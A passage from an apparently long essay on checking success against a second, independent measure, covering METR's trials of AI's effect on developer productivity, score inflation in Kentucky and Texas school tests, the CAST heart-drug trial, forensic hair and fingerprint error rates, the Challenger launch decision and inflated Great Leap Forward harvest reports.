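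Developers could plausibly log their hours and still miss the effect. Nobody did the same task twice, so no developer could compare a task's time with AI to its time without it. Each did about 15 tasks, some lasting minutes and others hours, so a difference of 19 per cent would be hard to see in one person's log. The developers could still predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the recorded times, with or without AI.

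Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might make an hour feel shorter, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. They had better evidence for five other factors, including the developers' overoptimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their own projects, and the AI's unreliability (developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions). The researchers warn against applying the result to newcomers, small projects or later models.

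### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. It estimated a 4 per cent reduction for the new developers, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals included zero.

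METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true gain was probably larger. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One told METR that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the least likely to be recorded, much as rejected applicants are missing from an employer's records. In this case, the missing tasks would make AI look less helpful than it was.

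There is slight evidence in the data that developers can partly tell where AI will help. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can overstate value, since a researcher who builds an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week hasn't gained a week if she would never have built it by hand. For March 2025, respondents recalled a gain in value of about 1.3 times. METR's first trial measured a slowdown around that time, though in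 a different group.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected a common mistake or overcorrected for it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. Only two had published work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

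The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, found that scores on the company's index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company speeding up.

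Both numbers could be right. Suppose AI makes half of the work on a project 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for a model to train, takes as long as before. The project then needs 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 per cent, of the original time, so it runs about 1.85 times as fast. The polls may still be inaccurate, and outsiders can't check METR's other evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

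One newer design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back awkward tasks, because METR chose the task. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it can't show how either compares with no AI.

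Outside METR, the evidence on coding assistants is mostly favourable, but much of it depends on how researchers measure productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found more positive results than neutral or negative ones. It cautions that perceived gains and observed performance may differ, and that a questionnaire with only positive statements can record harm only as disagreement. A developer who says that AI makes her more productive might mean that her work has become more pleasant. This ambiguity doesn't explain the result of METR's first trial, because METR asked those developers about time.

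### A famous result in dispute

Many people would attribute such misjudgements to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, beating only 12 per cent of the others, but guessed they were at the 62nd. The best students slightly underestimated themselves.

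Much of this pattern can arise even if unskilled people know as much about their own ability as skilled people do. Suppose everybody guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. People in the bottom quarter are at the 12th or 13th percentile on average, so they overestimate themselves by about 47 points. People in the top quarter are at about the 87th on average, so they underestimate themselves by about 27. A graph of these guesses looks like Kruger and Dunning's.

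Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, used methods that avoid this problem and found little sign of the effect in people's estimates of their own intelligence. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated two of the original studies with thousands of people and concluded that low performers really were somewhat worse at telling whether their answers were right. The effect may therefore be real but much smaller than the famous graph suggests. In any case, METR's developers were highly skilled, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for their mistake.

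### When experience trains judgement

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback on a representative range of their judgements, from wicked ones, where the feedback is missing, late or misleading. His best-known example is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who seemed brilliant at predicting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, but he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands.

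Weather forecasters work in a kind environment. They learn within a day whether it rained, whether or not they predicted rain, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. American forecasters have long been well calibrated, so when they give a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. Einhorn's waiter also gets quick and accurate feedback, since he can count his tips after every meal. But his service has already influenced the tips, so more years of practice would only make him more confident.

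Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions under pressure without consciously comparing options. They had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders and chess players can meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks or predict distant political events generally can't, because the cues are too weak. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

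The conditions apply to tasks, not professions. Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when people have skill in some parts of their job and none in others, and they note that such people may not know where the boundary lies. The developers METR studied had years of feedback on how long a bug takes to fix, but none on how long the same bug would have taken with a different tool. Physicians learn the outcome of some judgements within hours and never learn the outcome of others. Forensic examiners rarely find out for certain whether they were right.

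## Professions and schools tested against a second measure

Schools, heart specialists and forensic laboratories each took years of good results as proof that their methods worked. Pupils' test scores rose, heart patients' pulses became more regular, and juries convicted the suspects whom examiners had matched to the evidence. Later, a second measurement of what people in each field cared about called this apparent success into question.

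### An old test in a new year

In the 1980s many American states and school districts began publishing test scores and judging schools by them. Scores often rose in the first few years, and researchers disagreed about whether pupils were learning more or only getting better at one test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, investigated this in a large, poor urban district, which they agreed not to name. The district used one commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

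The table shows the median school's mathematics result as a grade equivalent. A score of 3.7 is average for pupils in the seventh month of third grade, and a school year counts as ten months.

| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

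The district's published scores dipped in 1987 and then recovered. But on Test C, the schools scored about four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. Test C also compared pupils with an older and weaker national sample. After the researchers corrected for this, the median school scored 3.7, six months below its result on Test B. One school scored more than three years lower on Test C.

The pupils had no reason to try hard on a test that didn't count, which might explain their lower scores. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a second version of Test B that didn't count either. Those pupils scored within a month of their official results. Practice on the first version may have hidden a small loss of effort, but poor motivation can't easily explain a six-month gap.

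The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same material as Test B with different kinds of questions, and used two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading. The reading results were less consistent, and the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant." It also points out that the study named neither the district nor its tests, so other researchers couldn't repeat it. But Koretz and colleagues could hardly have done the study without this anonymity, since many districts had refused to take part. One that had agreed withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

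### Kentucky and Texas

A state can avoid this secrecy by comparing its own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in every state. NAEP has no consequences for individual teachers or pupils. Each pupil answers only some of its questions, so it can cover much more material than an ordinary test.

Kentucky introduced a new state test, KIRIS, in 1992 and paid rewards to schools whose results improved. By 1997 scores had risen in every subject at every level of school, and a state spokeswoman told White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, that officials were "real happy with the gains". But teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity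 with the test than to improved knowledge.

In a 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, with results on other tests. Fourth-graders' reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS in two years, but had hardly changed on the national NAEP test. In mathematics, the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times those on NAEP. Kentucky had designed KIRIS around its own teaching standards so that preparing for the test would mean teaching the right things. In *Education Week* (2008), Koretz argued that such a design doesn't prevent score inflation, because teachers can still neglect important material that the test is unlikely to cover.

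RAND's study of Texas provides figures for a comparison in common units. The state's test, TAAS, and NAEP use different scales, so Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. If the average on a test rises by 3 points and its standard deviation is 15, for example, the gain is 0.2. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, the gains were:

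| | TAAS | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| White pupils | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Black and Hispanic pupils | up to 0.49 | 0.15 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.31 takes an average pupil to the 62nd percentile of the earlier scores, and a gain of 0.13 only to the 55th. White pupils' gain on NAEP was about two fifths of their gain on TAAS. Texas did improve, especially in fourth-grade mathematics, where it gained more than the country overall. But in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, its NAEP gains were close to the national gains.

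The two tests also showed different trends in the score gap between white and black pupils. On TAAS the gap shrank, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which had grown slightly. Some strong pupils may have reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Klein and colleagues then gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. When the researchers compared school averages, the correlation was only 0.02, although school averages on the three other tests agreed closely with one another. This may be because some schools coached their pupils for TAAS much more than others did. Coaching a whole school raises its average without changing which of its pupils score highest. The researchers were reluctant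 to draw conclusions from 20 schools that they hadn't chosen as a representative sample of the state.

Another RAND team had praised Texas's NAEP results earlier that year. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent contradiction, which became public two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Much of the contradiction arose because the teams asked different questions. The first team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP.

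### Other reasons for the gap

Pupils may try less hard on NAEP than on a test that decides whether they graduate. But if their effort is equally low every time, it lowers each NAEP score by a similar amount and leaves the gain unchanged. Motivation could explain the gap only if effort on NAEP fell from one test to the next or effort on the state test rose.

Differences in curriculum are harder to rule out. Suppose a state wants its fourth-graders to learn more about fractions, and half its test covers fractions but only a tenth of NAEP does. If teachers succeed, scores on the state test will rise faster than NAEP scores, even though all of the gain reflects real learning. Klein and colleagues doubted that reading and mathematics in Texas could differ enough from the rest of the country to explain so large a gap.

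More recent data show a smaller gap. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the years around the pandemic and periods in which a state changed its test. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. In Texas in the 1990s, the gap in white pupils' reading scores had grown by 0.09 every two years. The researchers consider the recent gap consistent both with inflated scores and with state tests that follow the state's curriculum more closely.

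Attaching stakes to a test can change what its scores mean, as Campbell's law predicts. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, argue that test designers should plan for this from the start. Evidence that a test measures learning well when nothing depends on the result is not enough to justify using it to reward or punish schools.

### Drugs that steadied the heart

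After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s found that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. They could see within days whether a drug suppressed the beats by having the patient wear a portable recorder for 24 hours. Testing whether the drug prevented deaths would have taken years and thousands of patients.

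The number of extra beats was a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, here survival. By that measure, the new drugs encainide and flecainide were very successful. In a pilot study published in 1988, each drug suppressed extra beats as much as intended in about four out of five patients. A placebo did the same in more than one out of three, because extra beats come and go by themselves. American regulators had approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986 for patients with more serious rhythm problems, but many doctors also prescribed them to patients whose extra beats caused no symptoms.

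The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US National Institutes of Health began in 1987, tested whether suppression saved lives. Some doctors thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. The trial worked as follows:

1. Doctors recruited patients who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats.
2. They tried the drugs on each patient until one of them removed at least 80 per cent of the extra beats.
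3. They randomly assigned the patients for whom this worked to continue with that drug or to take a matching placebo.
4. They counted deaths.

The second step favored the drugs because it excluded patients in whom they had failed. Anyone who trusted the surrogate would have expected the remaining patients to do better on the drug than on the placebo.

The trial's safety board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide in April 1989. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

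| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients who received it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who didn't.

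A doctor could hardly have noticed this. Among 50 such patients, she would have expected about four deaths in ten months with the drugs instead of two without them, and each would have looked like the result of the heart disease. Patients whose extra beats disappeared may even have seemed to do better than the others. In 1995 Sidney Goldstein and colleagues reported that patients in the trial whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a lower risk of dying than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Easy suppression was partly a sign of a healthier heart, so a doctor could have credited the drugs with the survival of patients who were already at lower risk.

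Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs that suppressed them could also cause it. The drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In damaged muscle, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the fatal rhythm that doctors were trying to prevent. A surrogate is reliable for judging a treatment only if the treatment affects the real outcome mainly through the surrogate. If removing the extra beats had prevented one death per hundred patients while the drugs' other effects caused six, the recorder would have shown the reduction in extra beats but not the harm.

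Some surrogates work well. Drugs that keep the amount of HIV in a patient's blood very low also keep patients alive, and regulators could approve them sooner without waiting for deaths. Researchers know this surrogate works because they checked it against illness and survival in several trials. A surrogate that works for one kind of drug may still fail for another that affects the body differently.

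### Matches, confessions and convictions

For much of the twentieth century, forensic examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects under a microscope. If the colour, thickness and pigment looked alike, they reported a match. Nobody knew how often hairs from two different people would look alike, so examiners had no sound basis for saying how strong the evidence was.

A jury that convicts because of an examiner's match can't independently confirm that match. But juries usually convicted the suspects examiners had matched, and some suspects confessed, so examiners could easily believe they had been proved right. Suppose an examiner matches 100 suspects, 20 of whom are innocent, and juries convict 95. At least 15 innocent people are convicted, but the examiner's record looks 95 per cent correct.

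A confession can also influence forensic examiners. Saul Kassin and colleagues (2012) studied people who had falsely confessed before DNA evidence cleared them. Invalid or improper forensic science had also contributed to 63 per cent of these cases. When a case included several kinds of faulty evidence, the confession had usually come first. An examiner who knew about the confession had a reason to see a match, and the match then seemed to confirm the confession.

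In 2002 the FBI's Max Houck and Bruce Budowle published DNA tests of hairs from past cases, which provided a second measure of the examiners' work. Of 80 hairs that examiners had matched under the microscope, nine, or 11 per cent, came from someone else. This is the share of matches that were wrong, which is different from the false-positive rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many comparisons the examiners had made between hairs from different people.

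In one case, a jury in Washington, DC, convicted Santae Tribble of murder in 1980 after an FBI examiner testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched his. The prosecutor suggested that there might be only one chance in ten million that the hair was someone else's. DNA tests in 2012 found that none of the 13 hairs from the stocking was his, and that one came from a dog.

After Tribble's case and others like it, the FBI agreed to review its old hair testimony with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and an association of defence lawyers. In 2015 they reported on 268 trials in which examiners had given evidence against the defendant. The testimony had overstated the science in 257 of them, or 96 per cent. Courts had sentenced the defendant to death in 33 of these, and nine of the 33 had since been executed. The reviewers read transcripts and didn't re-examine the hairs, so the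 96 per cent figure doesn't measure how often hair comparison is wrong or how many defendants were innocent.

### Tests with known answers

Two official reports called for evidence that convictions can't provide. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person with a high degree of certainty. The committee recommended research on error and bias, an independent federal institute to oversee the field, and laboratories independent of police and prosecutors.

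In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) set out a more exact requirement, that researchers give many examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the mistakes. This is called a black-box study because it measures how often examiners are right, regardless of how they reach their conclusions. It works like the hidden answer key that Zhou used to audit an AI judge.

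PCAST found good evidence for simple DNA analysis but none for bite-mark comparison. It judged fingerprint comparison valid, but with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. In an FBI study, examiners wrongly matched 6 of 3,628 pairs of prints from different people, about 1 in 604. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306, and PCAST wanted juries to hear that figure. In another study, the rate was much higher, about 1 in 24.

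The FBI objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria for validity, and the National District Attorneys Association accused it of ignoring a large body of research. Firearms examiners also said it had dismissed many relevant studies. PCAST invited critics to send it any studies it had missed, and in 2017 it reported none of them changed its conclusions.

Fingerprint examiners argue more convincingly that an average error rate for volunteers in a study may not apply to an experienced examiner with a clear print, and that in real cases a second examiner often checks the result. But the second examiner may know what the first one decided. In 2004 three FBI examiners linked an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings, and a court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police, who had doubted the match from the start, then matched the print to another man.

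Reform has been uneven. Congress never created the independent institute, and in 2017 the Justice Department let a national commission on forensic science lapse. Committees organised by NIST write standards that most laboratories don't have to follow. NIST concluded in a 2023 review that bite-mark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation. The same year, Maryland's highest court barred a firearms examiner from testifying that bullets had come from a particular gun, and a change to the federal rules of evidence required judges to examine expert opinions more strictly. Old cases still take years to reopen. In April 2025 a Louisiana judge overturned the murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had been on death row since 1998 partly because of bite-mark evidence.

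Houston has gone further than most cities. Its forensic laboratory is independent of the police, and its managers slip invented cases with known answers into the ordinary workload, so examiners don't know when they are being tested.

### What the checks cost and what they changed

| | School tests | Heart drugs | Hair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the success went unchallenged | A few years in each place | About four years after the first approval | Decades |
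| What exposed the problem | Another test of the same subject | A randomised trial that counted deaths | DNA tests and a review of transcripts |
| What happened next | Some tests changed, but high stakes spread | Doctors soon prescribed the drugs much less | Testimony changed, but old cases reopened slowly |

The school check was cheap compared with the testing it checked. Koretz and colleagues spent four years on their research, according to Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), but the decisive step was giving 840 children an old test. The Hoover Institution quotes an estimate that Kentucky's state test alone cost between $120 million and $254 million in the 1995–96 school year. In the heart trial, by contrast, about 37 more patients on the drugs died than the placebo rate would predict. Many more people were taking the same drugs outside the trial, where nobody was comparing their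 deaths with those of similar patients.

Medicine changed fastest. Doctors could stop prescribing a drug without admitting that their whole profession had failed, and regulators had the power to limit its use. Regulators restricted encainide and flecainide in 1989, and encainide's manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 1991. Flecainide is still useful for some patients without serious heart damage.

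In 1998, Kentucky's legislature received a report whose authors were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without changes to the test (Education Week, 1998). The state dropped KIRIS after that year's round. But the Texas system became the foundation of the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 (*Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*), two years after Klein and colleagues questioned its results. The Act also required states to take part in NAEP, which gave every state a regular second measure. But it set no penalty for a gap between the two measures, and a state could keep rewarding schools for gains that didn't appear on NAEP.

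Courts found it harder to change course because a conviction is meant to be final. A prisoner usually has to show that the faulty testimony could have affected the verdict, sometimes long after the police have lost or destroyed the hairs.

### When the second measure is poor

A second measure may be too noisy to show whether a particular result is inflated. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. reardon and colleagues put NAEP's typical error for two-year changes since 2015 at 0.046 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap between state tests and NAEP. In a single state, chance could therefore hide the gap or double it. The gap becomes clear only when researchers average hundreds of comparisons.

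The researchers could estimate a state's true NAEP trend more accurately from the state's own test than from its NAEP results. They corrected for the state test's average bias and gave less weight to unusually large changes, which reduced the typical error to 0.025. But they needed NAEP results to measure that average bias. The correction might fail in a year when the bias differs from the average, and the bias varied from about zero in 2011–13 to 0.085 in 2013–15.

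The rules for counting errors can also make a check too lenient. In a large FBI-backed study, firearms examiners made 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They wrongly declared a match in 20, correctly ruled one out in 961, and called the other 1,861 inconclusive. The error rate is 0.7 per cent if "inconclusive" counts as an acceptable answer, but 2 per cent if the inconclusive answers are left out. Examiners who know they are being tested may also choose "inconclusive" more often than they would at work, so we can't tell from the study how often they make mistakes in real cases.

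Kentucky's NAEP results also became doubtful because more pupils were excluded from the test. The state's average in fourth-grade reading rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, which looked like real progress. But Lauress Wise, who analysed the results for the federal government, noted that the share of pupils excluded because of disabilities or limited English had risen from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. If the additional 5 per cent had taken the test and scored 40 points below the others, the average would have been 2 points lower and the gain only 3.9 points, slightly too small to be statistically significant.

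Researchers had earlier used NAEP to check KIRIS, but Wise used KIRIS scores to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done on NAEP. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, officials relied on these estimates to declare the gain as large as they had first reported. The Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?* objects that teachers had probably read the KIRIS reading test aloud to most of these pupils.

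## Case histories of institutions that lost their outside check

Kentucky could compare its own test with a federal one whose questions it didn't write. NASA had a similar source of evidence about the space shuttle's boosters, because engineers took them apart after almost every flight and measured the damage. But NASA's managers decided how much damage was acceptable, and they accepted more as the damage got worse.

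### How damaged seals became acceptable

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rubber at all.

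"An Accident Rooted in History," a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, follows the damage from flight to flight. The table shows four turning points.

| Flight | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the reviews before the next launch |
| February 1984 | Two rings had eroded | Accepted that rings might erode, by up to 0.090 inches |
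| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring in two joints between segments | Accepted the risk |
| April 1985 | One ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The figure of 0.090 inches was the calculated maximum erosion. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the Commission that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed. He thought a weak leak test had missed the faulty ring. The damage was in a joint at the rocket's nozzle, but the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested that it should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the joints between segments.

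NASA tried to fix the problem by running the leak test on the nozzle joints at a higher pressure. The air forced into the joint could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, and at ignition hot gas shot through those holes in narrow jets. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could contribute to the damage, but they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

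In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. A Thiokol manager told the Commission that NASA had asked the company to do this. Mulloy said he rejected Thiokol's request, but staff marked the problem as closed anyway, five days before Challenger's launch. The launch constraint therefore didn't come up in the final review.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. In the company's tests, a squeezed ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, but a ring at 50°F lost contact and hadn't regained it after ten minutes. Managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, and they saw no pattern because some of those flights had taken place on warm days. In the joints between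 segments, heat had damaged rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off with its booster joints at about 31°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know the engineers still objected.

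### A safety factor that wasn't there

Officials had argued that a ring had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded it only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman compared this to a bridge in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam shouldn't have cracked at all.

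Feynman found the same gradual loosening in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have begun by requiring two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. American aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After inspectors found cracks, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power. This was the earliest anyone had seen a crack, so the factor of two had disappeared. Some recent tests had found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA also argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

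By contrast, a separate group tested each new version of the shuttle's flight software, acting like a customer who distrusted the programmers. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times, and NASA treated each one as serious and investigated its cause. Feynman saw no decline in standards there, though managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the programme.

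Managers and engineers also gave very different estimates of the risk on each flight:

| Source of the estimate | Loss of the shuttle | Failure of the main engines |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's management | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 (NASA's) or 1 in 10,000 (the manufacturer's) |
| An outside consultant to NASA | Not given | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The shuttle's first 24 flights, all completed safely, could hardly show whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. If it was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, NASA still had a 79 per cent chance of that record. By Bayes' rule, the successes favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.27. There was much more evidence from other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The range safety officer who compiled these figures thought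 that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA's officials replied that the figures came from unmanned rockets. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in about 68.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger because she wanted an example of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how NASA's records changed her mind. She had assumed that Mulloy broke the rules when he waived the launch constraint. But at NASA a constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document recording the outcome. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared in the charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA assumed that some risk would always remain.

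Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeatedly saw damage as a sign of danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. Each time, the next flight succeeded and the decision became a precedent. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had helped write the earlier assessments, so she rejected the view that reckless managers had overruled honest engineers for years.

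Her account also helps explain why outside reviewers didn't intervene. A launch review began with thick packets of charts and arguments that could last all day. By the time it reached the top level, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory evidence. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers considered it serious.

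In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, Allinson (1998) accuses her of excusing the people responsible. Her own book describes how senior officials deliberately weakened NASA's internal safety system and cut spending on tests. Allinson argues that these were choices, and that calling the result a mistake makes it sound trivial. He also points out that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. In his view, following the rules didn't settle whether launching was right, because some situations require people to break them.

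Vaughan's case against the Commission is also weaker in places than she suggests. She objects that it quoted NASA engineer Leon Ray as calling the joint's design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that making no change to it was unacceptable. The Commission's chapter on the history of the joint reports Ray's words correctly, although its opening summary is looser. In 1979 Ray also drafted a memo calling Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan treats the word "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo by Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly as a routine label for a type of failure, but in the same memo Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, he was the only one who objected to her interpretation, complaining that she made them sound like puppets.

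Vaughan may be right that most people followed NASA's procedures, and Allinson may still be right to blame them. If an organisation sets its own limits and can relax them after each bad result, following its rules is weak evidence of safety. Vaughan's account gained support in 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing, and NASA had also come to accept damage from foam strikes after earlier flights. At a NASA lunch after the accident, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again," Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

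### Harvests on paper

During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the officials who reported the grain harvest had strong reasons to exaggerate it, and few people could safely contradict them. The Communist Party merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants into industry and construction. Local leaders competed to report record crops, and the statisticians who might have corrected them worked under the same local party committees.

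In September 1958 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, reported that a county in Guangxi had harvested 130,434 jin of rice from one mu of land. That is about 980 tonnes per hectare, more than a hundred times a good modern yield. Peasants had moved ripening plants from many fields into one. Visitors could see the crowded field, but they couldn't judge the rest of the county's harvest from it.

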